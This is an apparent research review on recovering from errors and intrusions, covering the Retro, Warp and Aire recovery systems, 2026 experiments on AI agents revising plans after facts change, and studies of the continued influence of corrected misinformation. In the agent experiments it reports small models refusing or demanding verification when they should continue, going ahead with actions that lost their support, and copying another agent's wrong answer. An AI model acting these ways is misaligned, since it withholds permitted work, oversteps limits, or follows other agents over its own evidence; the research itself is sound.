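Retro repaired six of ten test cases without help. In two others, a person had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, a person had to redo some work. With Retro running, programs took 35–127% longer and the logs grew by 4–150 GB a day, depending on the workload.

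A year later, Chandra, Kim and colleagues extended the method to websites with a system called Warp, described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*. A browser extension records what users click and type. If a repair changes a page that someone visited, Warp opens the corrected page in a copy of the browser and repeats the user's input. If the input no longer fits, for example because the attacker had created the page and it no longer exists, Warp records a conflict and asks the user about it at the next login. In tests on a wiki with 100 simulated users, Warp repaired the damage from five attacks and one administrator's mistake. Only four users had conflicts to settle, three of them after the same attack. The site handled 24–27% fewer page visits per second with Warp installed.

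Warp's repair times show how the work of undoing an attack can grow even when software has recorded every dependency it needs. The first three rows of the table concern an attack that runs a malicious script in victims' browsers. In the fourth row, the attacker tricks victims into working under the attacker's account.

| Test | Page visits rerun | Database queries rerun | Original run | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
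| Script attack near the end, 100 users | 14 of 1,011 | 258 | 180 s | 18 s |
| Script attack near the start, 100 users | 14 of 1,011 | 1,800 | 178 s | 67 s |
| Script attack, 5,000 users | 14 of 50,011 | 281 | 8,862 s | 48 s |
| Account attack, 100 users | 1,005 of 1,005 | 19,799 | 175 s | 1,645 s |

The third row supports the argument that undo continues to take little work. With 50 times as many users, repair took less than three times as long, because most of the extra activity was unrelated to the attack. But when the same attack came early instead of late, Warp had to rerun seven times as many database queries, since later users had worked with data that the attack affected. For the account attack, the fix applied to every login, so Warp reran everything, which took nine times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues attribute part of this slowness to the prototype code,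 but faster code would not reduce the number of actions to rerun.

A user's decision may no longer hold even when Warp reports no conflict. In an example from the paper, a bank's website shows a customer a balance of $1,000 instead of the correct $2,000. The customer's clicks work equally well on the corrected page, so Warp repeats them and reports no conflict. But someone who saw $1,000 might have put off paying a bill. A programmer can add a function to flag such changes, but only if they can predict which figures people will act on. Warp repeats whatever input still fits, while the mail system cancels deletions that might have depended on changed text. Both rely on defaults because neither has a record of the user's reasons.

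### How Aire passes repairs between services

Retro works within one computer, and Warp within one website. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, presented Aire, which repairs services run by different organisations. They rejected a central coordinator because no single party would have every organisation's trust. They also didn't want repairs to wait until every service was online, partly because an attacker could delay recovery by adding an unreachable server.

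Each service therefore runs its own copy of Aire. Aire attaches an identifier to every request and response between services, and both sides store it. It also logs each service's database reads and writes. When an administrator cancels a harmful request, Aire restores the data that the request changed and reruns the later requests that depended on it. If this changes anything the service sent to another, Aire sends the other service a repair message. The message can replace or delete an old request, add a request that should have happened, or replace an old response. The receiving service then repairs itself in the same way and may send repair messages of its own.

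When a rerun request needs an answer from a service that has not yet replied, Aire treats the missing answer as an ordinary timeout so that the local repair can finish. If the answer arrives later, Aire repairs the result again.

Chandra and colleagues argue informally that this process eventually leaves every service in a state consistent with the attack never having happened. Repairs move forward in time, and once all services are correct up to one affected message, Aire can correct the next. They assume that every service is reachable and accepts its repairs, and that rerunning a program with the same inputs gives the same result. To meet the second condition, Aire records random numbers and other unpredictable values for reuse. If an AI agent's language model might answer differently on a second run, the recovery system would need to record its answers too.

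For a time, some services will be repaired and others will not. In tightly coupled software this could be dangerous. For example, a lock service should let only one program use something at a time, but during a partial repair two programs might both hold the lock. Web services are more tolerant because they are already built to handle other clients changing shared data at any moment, and a repair looks like one more such change. This loose coupling makes it possible to correct each service separately. Chandra and colleagues examined ten popular services, including Dropbox and Salesforce, and found that all of them offered a basic interface that allows such changes. Five also kept version histories, which might need branches so that a repaired history could exist beside the original.

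### Four attacks and what it cost to undo them

Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attack that had spread between web services in this way, so they built four. The largest attack involved a login service, a question-and-answer forum called Askbot and a code-sharing site called Dpaste, which together had 183,000 lines of code. An administrator left on a debugging option that made the login service approve any e-mail address. The attacker used it to join Askbot as someone else and post a question containing code. Askbot then copied the code to Dpaste. When the administrator cancelled the request that had turned the option on, Aire removed the false registration, the question and the copied code, and kept the legitimate users' posts.

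The other three attacks used linked spreadsheets. In one, an administrator mistakenly put the attacker on a list of authorised users, and a script copied the list to two spreadsheets, which the attacker then altered. In another, the administrator left the list open to everyone, so the attacker could add themselves to it. In the last, the attacker corrupted a cell in one spreadsheet and a script copied the error to a second. Aire repaired the services in all four cases.

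Aire added 19% processing overhead to Askbot when users were reading and 30% when they were writing. Its logs took 6–9 KB per request, or 8–12 GB a day under full load, so a 3 TB disk would hold about eight to twelve months of logs. In a test with 100 legitimate users, Askbot handled 2,196 requests and Aire had to rerun 105 of them. The repair took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original execution, but the prototype couldn't serve users during the repair. Adapting each existing application took fewer than 100 lines of server code.

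These figures compare well with recovery by hand. Chandra (2013), in *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications*, writes that administrators can spend days on it without being sure they have found every trace of an attack. In the formula for undo cost, Aire brings finding close to zero once someone has identified the original mistake, and turns much of the checking and repair into computer time. But the services have to adopt the software and bear the overhead of logging every day, whether or not anyone ever needs to undo something. A later system, presented in *Sanare Pluggable Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications*, is easier to adopt because it doesn't require changes to the application's code. It uses machine learning to match requests with the database changes they caused.

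### Partners that refuse or do not answer

Each service controls which repairs it accepts, because an attacker could otherwise use repair messages to rewrite other people's records. As a result, a mistake can remain in one service after a linked service has requested a correction.

Chandra and colleagues repeated the Askbot test with Dpaste offline. The login service and Askbot repaired themselves immediately, which stopped further attacks by the same route. Aire queued the message for Dpaste and, when Dpaste came back, removed the attacker's code there too. In another run Dpaste never returned, and Aire eventually reported the failure to Askbot's administrator, who would have to deal with it by hand.

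In the spreadsheet tests, the researchers let a user's credentials for one service expire, so that service rejected the repairs. Aire treated it as if it were offline. The next time the user logged in to one of the other services, that service displayed the waiting repairs. If the user renewed the credentials, the repairs went ahead.

Some refusals are permanent, because a service that has deleted its old logs can't repair requests from that period. If a service doesn't run Aire, Aire can't repair it or anything that the mistake reached through it. Aire can notify an administrator that a repair did not get through. The notification identifies the next organisation to contact, but it doesn't show how many others may have relied on that organisation's data.

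### Users who had already acted

If a service has acted on a wrong response from another service, Aire can send it the corrected response, and the receiving service will rerun whatever followed. Aire can't do the same for people. Askbot had sent its users a daily e-mail that included the attacker's question. Aire couldn't recall the e-mail, so it sent Askbot's administrator a version without the question, and the administrator would have to decide whether to tell the recipients. One user had downloaded the attacker's code from Dpaste. Dpaste notified that user, but no one could tell from its records whether the user had run the code or passed it on.

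Aire sent no correction to most people who had seen the attacker's question. The attacker posted it near the start of the test, so it appeared on pages that legitimate users later viewed. Aire worked out what those pages should have contained, which accounts for most of the 105 rerun requests. But it can send a corrected response only to a client that has supplied an address for corrections, and the users' ordinary browsers had not supplied one.

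Chandra and colleagues suggest that Aire could be extended to identify leaks by listing each time a service returned confidential data that it would not have returned after the repair. A similar list of people who saw a wrong output would shorten the search for decisions that depended on it, but someone would still have to ask each person what they had done.

Chandra and colleagues' conference slides on Aire describe an online shop that takes customers' addresses from Facebook. An attacker changes a customer's address on Facebook, and the shop and its billing service copy the false one. Aire can restore the right address in all three places. But if the shop has already sent a parcel to the false address, someone has to recover or replace the parcel.

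The prototypes are strong evidence that software can trace and repair dependencies within cooperating systems with moderate overhead. But the mail, Warp and Aire tests all used simulated users, which can load a page containing a false statement but don't cancel a meeting or hire a contractor because of it. The tests therefore provide no estimate of how many such decisions people make outside those systems.

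The building firm would have the same difficulty. Suppose its schedule, its purchasing system and the bracket seller all ran Aire. Once someone corrected the date from 8 June to 15 June, Aire would send the new date to the purchasing system, which would redo its order and send the new one to the seller. The seller could accept it, or refuse until the firm agreed to pay the $100 charge. If the panel supplier also ran Aire, its software would receive the new date, but any panels already made would still need storage. The site manager, who had read the schedule in a browser, would receive nothing, so the crew would still arrive on the 8th unless someone rang.

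## Experiments on AI agents whose facts change after they have decided

Unlike the simulated users in the Warp and Aire tests, AI agents make decisions based on what they read, so researchers can change a fact after an agent has planned around it and score how well the agent corrects its plans. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, all in synthetic settings with invented companies or ready-made test tasks. The results are therefore evidence of how well agents find and check decisions that depend on a changed fact, but much weaker evidence of what repairs cost.

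### Storing the reason for each conclusion

Most of these experiments build on truth maintenance, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. A truth maintenance program stores a reason with each conclusion. When a premise turns out to be false, the program uses the stored reasons to find every conclusion that depended on it, and withdraws only those with no other support. Doyle later wrote that the method applies to much more than beliefs, so it can also cover plans and decisions.

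Suppose the building firm had stored a reason beside each entry in its plans. The crew's move to the site on 8 June would carry the reason "trusses arrive on 8 June", and the safety inspection on 22 June would carry "trusses arrive before 22 June". When someone corrected the delivery date to 15 June, the program would withdraw the crew's move and keep the inspection, without anyone having to phone around the site.

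Doyle's program worked from recorded reasons. An agent's reasons are usually scattered through conversations, tool results and its own notes, and often they aren't written down at all. In *How LLM Agents Reshape Financial Knowledge Graphs*, a survey of agents that maintain financial records, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) list an unresolved problem: how an agent can identify which earlier conclusions need to change after someone corrects a record.

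Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, avoided this difficulty by supplying the links by hand. Each of their 100 test cases had a chain of memories in which the first supported the second, and an agent had used the second for the third. After a fact changed, their system answered 3 of 300 questions wrongly. When they stopped it from following the chain, it answered 11 wrongly, a difference too small to rule out chance. They left recovering the links from ordinary text to future work.

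StateGraph, a system that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, tries to recover the links between statements. For each pair that might be related, it uses a language model to assess whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, the step that proposes possible links found only 62.5% of the real ones. Without the check for other reasons a statement might still hold, the system wrongly withdrew 21% of sound statements, up from 5%.

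### Repairing a plan through four changes of fact

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether such links are good enough for repair. The test used 120 invented workflows, divided equally among procurement, scheduling and resource allocation. In a procurement workflow, for example, an agent chooses a supplier that meets certain rules, and that choice determines the spending, approval and reminders that follow.

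The agent first received the rules and a directory of the available records that listed their fields but not the values. It chose which records to read and wrote a plan of about 15 decisions. Retinraj then changed the facts four times. The first change affected the plan, the second altered which options were eligible or their order, the third was irrelevant, and the fourth reversed or adjusted something late. After each change, one of five methods updated the plan. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right, and any mistake a method left in place carried over to the next round.

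In full recomputation, the model redid every decision from all the current facts. A second method did the same from a running summary of about 1,200 characters. A third picked eight decisions and eight records by matching keywords. The other two used dependency graphs. Software followed the links from the changed fact, and the model redid only the decisions those links led to. A model had built the extracted graph from the rules, the plan and the records that the agent had read. The complete graph came from the answer key, so it shows what tracking could achieve if no links were missing.

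Retinraj ran each workflow twice with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol costs 20 times as much per word as Luna. The costs below cover the original plan, any graph or summary, and all four updates.

| Method | Correct plans, Luna | Correct plans, Sol | Cost per 1,000 workflows, Luna | Cost per 1,000 workflows, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 99.4% | 100% | $1.60 | $27.29 |
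| Running summary | 61.1% | 99.6% | $2.41 | $47.12 |
| Keyword matching | 24.8% | 24.3% | $1.17 | $21.34 |
| Extracted graph | 87.6% | 73.3% | $1.55 | $24.50 |
| Complete graph | 98.0% | 100% | $0.92 | $15.42 |

With the complete graph, the models redid about six decisions per update instead of 15, got nearly every plan right and cost over 40% less than full recomputation. This is good evidence for Doyle's idea, although the cost excludes making the complete graph. With the extracted graph, the models also redid about six decisions per update, but they got between an eighth and a quarter of the plans wrong. The savings were only 3% with Luna and 10% with Sol, because using a model to extract the links added to the cost.

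Sol, the more expensive model, did worse with its own extracted graph. It had read 92.6% of the relevant records by the time it made its plans, while Luna had read 99.9%. Sol's graphs contained 82.4% of the true links, compared with 94.9% for Luna's. Retinraj warns against ranking the models by these figures, because they extracted links from different material. But the figures suggest that an agent that reads only what it needs can leave a poorer record for whoever has to revise its work.

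### How missing links affected the plans

Retinraj also deliberately damaged the extracted graphs, using 30 of the workflows with each model. Removing a nominal 30% of the links left no plan correct after any of the four updates. This partly reflects the scoring, which counts a plan as incorrect if even one decision is stale. If a plan needs six particular links and each has a 70% chance of surviving, all six survive about 12% of the time. If it needs twelve, all survive about 1% of the time. A fixed rule chose which links to remove, so the same kinds of link may have disappeared from many workflows. Removing a random 30% might have done somewhat less damage.

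In another test, the software checked only decisions that depended directly on the changed fact, and only 9.2% of plans were correct. It checked about two decisions per update, while following the whole chain of dependent decisions covered between five and six. Most of the decisions to revisit therefore depended on other decisions, which can make the work of undoing them compound. Retinraj's program generated these chains, so the test doesn't measure how common they are in real businesses.

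Adding false links did little harm. The models redid about nine decisions instead of six, and the share of correct plans hardly changed. A false link leads to an unnecessary check, while a missing link can leave a wrong decision in place unnoticed. But false links do little harm only if someone checks each decision before withdrawing it. In StateGraph, which changes the status of dependent statements without recomputing them, skipping the test of each proposed link raised the share of wrong withdrawals from 5% to 19%.

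### Enough evidence to decide, but not to repair

Retinraj inspected the failures of the extracted graphs and found that many had the same cause. An agent looking for a supplier might read supplier A's record, find that A meets the rules and stop there. Its plan is correct, and it doesn't need to read about suppliers B and C. The graph then links the decision to A. If A later becomes ineligible, the software correctly selects the decision for review, but the model receives only the records on the graph, which don't include B or C. The model can tell from these records that the choice is wrong, but it has no other supplier to replace A with.

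The evidence that was enough to make a decision may therefore not be enough to repair it. This differs from an unrecorded dependency, because here the software found the decision that needed repair. The site manager would have the same problem when moving the crew from the 8th to the 15th, which requires knowing whether the crew is free on the 15th and whether the other job can release it. Neither fact mattered on Monday, so even a perfect log of what the manager read would not include them.

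To test this explanation, Retinraj used the graph to choose which decisions to redo but gave the model every current fact. On the 30 workflows, Sol then got every plan right, up from 71%, while Luna barely improved. A cheaper remedy was to show the directory of records to the model that extracted the links, so that it could include suppliers B and C without seeing their details. On 60 new workflows, Sol again got every plan right and cost 4% less than with full recomputation. Luna got 84.8% right, compared with 99.6% when it recomputed everything. The new workflows came from the same generator, so they test the remedy only on the same kinds of problem.

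### Whether agents withdraw actions when they know the links

A complete graph helps only if the agent acts on it. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) tested this separately by giving models a list of planned actions and everything each one depended on. For instance, one action might need a piece of evidence, while another could use either that evidence or an independent source. After an event such as a correction or the loss of a permission, the model had to withdraw the actions that had lost their support and carry on with the rest.

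Three small open models attempted 350 scenarios with three versions of the instructions. At best, they withdrew 6% of the actions they should have withdrawn. In the largest set of scenarios, under the most detailed instructions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 of 372 such actions and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none. Llama and the smallest model usually proposed to go ahead anyway. Qwen2.5-7B did this less often, but it also tended to ask for verification or refuse when it should have continued, so it completed less useful work.

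These results don't show how frontier models behave, because the three models tested have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A cap on reply length may also have caused some of the errors. Sol's perfect score with Retinraj's complete graphs suggests that stronger models can do a closely related task very well. Small models can also learn it. After Abouzahra trained the 3-billion-parameter model on thousands of examples, it withdrew 63% to 86% of the actions it should have. However, it then reported none of the events that falsely claimed authority.

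In the simulation, an ordinary program with access to the true state of each scenario blocked every forbidden action. If the links are complete and trustworthy, it may be safer to have such a program do the withdrawing and have the model plan what comes next.

### Agents that already had the right evidence

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested six models that had inherited an outdated memory and could make only a limited number of checks. The models could nearly always use the right record once they had it, but they seldom chose to look at it. In one set of trials, 147 of 150 decisions matched the current facts when the experiment forced a check of the record that mattered, compared with 38 of 150 when it didn't. In a procurement setting, the figures were 146 and 36. This weakens one defense of loose coupling, which is that agents don't need a graph if they check important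 facts for themselves.

A model that has the evidence it needs can still answer wrongly after seeing another agent's answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and the material needed to answer it, then added a message containing another agent's answer. They tested five models on five sets of questions, with and without this message. The models answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases, and in 297 of these (11%) they changed to a wrong answer after seeing it. The rate reached 32% for one model writing database queries.

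The models were mostly copying. In 77 of 82 such changes the researchers examined, the model adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. When they rewrote messages to reverse the conclusion, accuracy moved with the conclusion in all 11 combinations they tried. Neither describing the message as unverified output from a tool nor letting the model answer before reading it made a clear difference.

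One question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football. The material described a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. When the model answered alone, it correctly chose 2010. After another agent answered 2005, the model quoted the passage about the league win, left out the cup win and answered 2005 too. A dependency graph built from the passages the model quoted would link its answer to a genuine source but miss the message that had changed it. If the other agent later withdrew its answer, the graph would not show that the model's answer needed rechecking.

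Messages from other agents often helped with questions that a model would otherwise have got wrong, so these results don't mean that agents should ignore one another. For models with their own evidence, the benefits and harms were roughly equal. Deleting a wrong message helped, but deleting a correct one lowered accuracy by over 20 percentage points. On the database queries, where most messages were wrong, deleting suspicious messages helped overall if at least 66% of those flagged were wrong. Of the messages flagged by a detector based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92% were wrong. On a set where few messages were wrong, the threshold was 94%, and 35% of the messages the detector flagged were wrong.

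The study mainly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and every question had a definite answer. The results still give reason to doubt that independent evidence will protect downstream actors. A truth maintenance program keeps a conclusion that has a second source of support, but an agent may have that second source and follow the first anyway.

### Correcting the record while the mistake remains

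Undoing an agent's work often includes editing its history, such as removing a failed step so that it doesn't distract the model. In the theory by Zhai and colleagues, an agent's beliefs are always reversible because software can edit the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested what happens when someone edits the history but leaves the mistake's effect in place (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026).

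In their first experiment, agents filled in grids such as a weekly plan, with a meal or a venue in each square. The researchers saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value. They then restored each moment with the wrong value still in the grid, varied the version of the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that were right at the end.

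The models got 50% of these squares right when the history was unedited. They got 66% right with a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% with a note of the same length that contained no information. In the last version, the researchers falsified the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself. The models then got 44% right, fewer than with the unedited history.

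The correct value was visible in both the truthful note and the falsified history, so seeing it was not enough to prevent the drop. Perhaps the models used the history as a list of what remained to be done and skipped a square that looked finished. But this would explain only part of the drop, since most of it came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The note also appeared as a message from the user and the falsified entry as the agent's own action, so the models may have been responding partly to the apparent source.

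Separate runs tested what a correction needs to contain. A note that only identified the wrong value had no clear effect, while a note that gave only the correct value produced most of the gain. For the building firm, this suggests that telling an agent "the trusses arrive on 15 June" will help more than telling it that 8 June was wrong.

The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. An agent made a change to a database, and the researchers varied both the message the agent received and whether the database actually contained the change. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

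| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message matched the database. A false failure message could also cause duplicates. In tasks where the step had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message and 4% after a true success message. The two messages also differed in wording, and only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may explain part of the result. The pattern was still clear in six of the eight models tested.

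Suppose the firm's software restored the purchasing agent's memory to Monday morning but left the bracket order with the seller. The agent would have no record of the order and might well place another. Editing an agent's memory is therefore safe only if someone has also removed the effects of the agent's actions, or if the edited memory describes the effects that remain.

### Recomputing everything instead

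Retinraj's test of full recomputation is the strongest result against dependency tracking. Given every current fact, GPT-6.1 Sol produced a correct plan after every change, in all 960 cases, for less than three cents per workflow. It needed no dependency graph and no record of why the agent had made its earlier decisions. In the formula for undo cost, this removes the cost of finding the dependent decisions and makes the cost of checking all decisions almost zero. The best graph Retinraj could extract matched this accuracy and saved 4%, which would rarely justify building it.

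Full recomputation doesn't always work so well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared StateGraph with a similar method, which gave a model the entire history of each case. They scored how accurately each identified the statements that no longer held, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The model with the full history scored 72.5 when those statements depended directly on the changed fact, but 42.6 when they were three or more steps away. StateGraph scored 82.7 and 75.1. The comparison used only 10 to 15 cases at each distance and one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off. The model also had to work out from conversations what depended on what, whereas Retinraj supplied explicit rules for every decision.

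So recomputation is probably better when one organisation has a list of its decisions, the rules behind them and all the current facts. The building firm might meet these conditions for its own purchasing. It could give the purchasing agent the corrected date and have it replan the month.

The firm cannot do this by itself across organisations. It doesn't know which other orders the panel supplier is making, what the supplier's machines are doing or how it sets priorities, and the supplier has good commercial reasons not to share this information. But the firm could send the new date to everyone who had access to the schedule and let them recompute their own plans. It would then need to know only who had received the date, not who had relied on it.

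Telling everyone moves the cost of checking to the recipients. In the earlier example, the firm spent $210 searching for dependent decisions and checking them. If each recipient spends five minutes on the new date, at $60 an hour, the total reaches $210 at 42 recipients. Telling everyone is therefore cheaper for a schedule with ten readers, where it would cost $50. With 1,000 readers it would cost $5,000, most of it spent by people whose plans were never affected. Automated recipients could check for a fraction of a cent each, which would make telling everyone cheaper at almost any scale, as long as they all have the facts and rules they need.

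Retinraj's workflows also leave out two drawbacks of planning again. Every decision had exactly one right answer, so recomputation could not replace one good choice with another. A real purchasing agent might pick a different bracket seller the second time, and the firm would have to cancel a sound order. If the first seller had already made plans of its own, recomputation would have created a new mistake to undo. Selective repair avoids this by leaving unaffected decisions alone.

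Nobody in the workflows had carried out a decision either. A real agent could allow for panels the supplier had already made only if someone added them to its facts. Someone would also have to tell the site manager, and people don't always stop relying on information when they learn it was wrong.

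## Experiments on people who relied on information later corrected

In what psychologists call the continued influence effect, a person learns that a claim was wrong but still reasons from it, often while remembering the correction. Most experiments on the effect use short invented news stories so that researchers can control what people read and when the correction arrives. These experiments are good evidence of how a correction affects people's judgments, but much weaker evidence of whether people go back and change what they have already done.

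### The warehouse fire

*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports the best-known experiments. American psychology students read a series of short messages about a stationery warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One message reported that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

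The students then answered questions in their own words. Some questions tested memory, such as what business the firm was in, and others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, but students who had read the false report were more likely to use the paint and gas in their explanations. The difference was large, with a d of 1.52. Used throughout this research, d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

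One explanation at the time was that readers draw conclusions from a claim as the story goes on, then fail to find and change them all after the correction. Finding those conclusions resembles the search for dependent decisions in software. But Johnson and Seifert found that students who received the correction immediately relied on the false report as much as those who received it later. If failing to change those conclusions were the whole explanation, the immediate correction should have worked better, because those students had less time to draw any.

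Another explanation is that readers form a mental model of what happened and only partly update it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports evidence for this from the models that 435 people formed of an invented news report. On this account, the site manager could remember that the trusses were coming on 15 June and still picture the roof finished by the 12th.

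A prompt correction may also reach people before they act, but the warehouse experiments don't show this benefit because the students had no actions to take.

### Smaller effects in later tests

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the false report. Those who had read the report gave these answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 in the control group and the 15 that an even split would give. The effect (d = 0.69) was less than half the size of the original, and the sample was so small that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

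Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave the story to 78 Americans online. The groups that received a correction mentioned paint and gas significantly less often than a group that never did, so the correction worked at least partly.

In another test, they compared people who read the false report and its correction with people who read only the correction, which mentioned that the closet had "reportedly" contained paint and gas. Both groups referred to these materials equally often. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence, reasoning that a denial can also put an idea into someone's head. Laurent and colleagues object that the result could equally mean that the correction removed the false report's effect.

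This matters to a firm that sends a correction to everyone who might have seen a mistake, since some recipients will learn of the mistake only from the correction. But earlier research cited by Connor Desai and Reimers found that corrections work better when they explicitly repeat the false claim. For a delivery date, "15 June, not 8 June" is probably better than "15 June" alone, because a reader who never saw the wrong date is unlikely to plan around it.

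### Two ways of measuring a correction

Researchers can compare corrected people with those who read the false claim but no correction, which measures how much the correction helped (the correction effect). They can also compare corrected people with those who never read the claim, which measures how much of the mistake's influence remains (the persistence effect). The second comparison is closer to the standard for undoing an action that Korth and colleagues called soundness, which requires things to end up as they could have been if the action had never happened.

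For example, suppose people rate a claim's likelihood at 20 out of 100 if they have never read it, 60 after reading it and 35 after a correction. The correction effect is 25 points (60 minus 35) and the persistence effect is 15 (35 minus 20). The correction has removed 25 of the 40 points the claim added, or more than 60% of its influence.

Confusion between these measures led to a dispute over a 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin, which pooled the results of 75 studies of false claims about science. They counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then combined them. The resulting d of 0.11 was too small to distinguish from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful.

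Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the null result came from pooling two different kinds of effect. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared the method to taking a dieter who lost five of the ten pounds he wanted to lose, averaging the five lost with the five not lost, and concluding that the diet had no effect. When Simmons analyzed the two effects separately in the same data, the correction effect was 0.48 and the persistence effect was 0.39.

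Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They meant "debunking" to refer to disproving a false belief, not just weakening it, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections may not publish failures, and those who study persistence may not publish cases where little influence remained. But they agreed that corrections help, and estimated the correction effect at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). At that size, the average corrected person believes the false claim less than about 65% of uncorrected people do.

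Corrections clearly change people's judgments, but the original information usually keeps some influence. How much is harder to establish. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence equivalent to a d of only about 0.1. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. The averages are more reliable as evidence that both effects exist than as estimates for a particular case.

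In some experiments, corrections removed all or nearly all of a false claim's influence. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which one false and damaging claim about a person strongly affected what readers thought of them. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment, and there was no evidence of any in the other two. In the first study of *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections fully countered favourable false claims, but unfavourable ones kept some of their influence. The corrections reduced the influence of both kinds by a similar amount, but the unfavourable claims had a stronger effect to begin with. A correction might therefore leave more of the effect in place if an agent wrongly reports that a supplier is unreliable than if it wrongly praises the supplier.

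### What makes a correction work better

The traditional advice is to provide an alternative explanation. Without one, readers who learn that the closet was empty no longer know why there were explosions, and the paint and gas still fit the story. Johnson and Seifert found that an alternative cause could reduce the effect. But when Connor Desai and Reimers told one group that the fire was arson, that group did not mention paint and gas clearly less often than the group that received only the correction. The groups had 25 and 21 people, too few to show whether the alternative helped.

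Many corrections to an agent's work include a replacement for the wrong information. Someone who learns that the trusses are coming on 15 June has no gap to fill, so the effect should be weaker than in the warehouse story. These experiments did not test dates, however. The effect may be stronger when an agent withdraws an explanation, such as why a project went over budget, without offering another. Similarly, the agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments gained more from learning the right value than from learning which value was wrong.

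Who makes the correction may also matter. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original mistake. This favours a correction from the scheduling agent itself, or at least through the same channel. Layout and wording probably matter less. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues ran four experiments for *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) and found that providing a correction mattered far more than its format.

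*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that explaining the continued influence effect to people beforehand reduced their reliance on a corrected claim but did not eliminate it.

The effects of corrections can also fade. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that people update their beliefs extremely well at first but seldom sustain the change, and links the relapse to forgetting. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* also found, in two experiments with 6,983 people, that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately.

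If forgetting is the main problem, a schedule has an advantage over a news story because the site manager can reopen the schedule before acting. Participants in the two online versions of the warehouse experiment could not go back to earlier messages.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People can also learn about the source of a mistake when it is corrected. If the manager learns that the agent got the truss date wrong, they may check the window date too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning.

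Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. It was right in all, half or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how many participants adopted its answer.

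In the first experiment, 123 students were told the right answer after each discussion, while another 128 students in the second were not. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive this feedback or not, and some of them saw a one-line hint instead of having a discussion. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's final answer after a discussion.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
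|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When participants received feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed that assistant about as often as one that had always been right. The difference between the two rates, 38% and 48%, is too small to rule out chance.

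The choice of final question explains much of the difference between the experiments. In the first two, participants felt unsure about that question, and 61% still followed the assistant after seeing it make four mistakes. In the third, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Feedback therefore protected people best when they had knowledge of their own, but people often consult an agent because they lack that knowledge.

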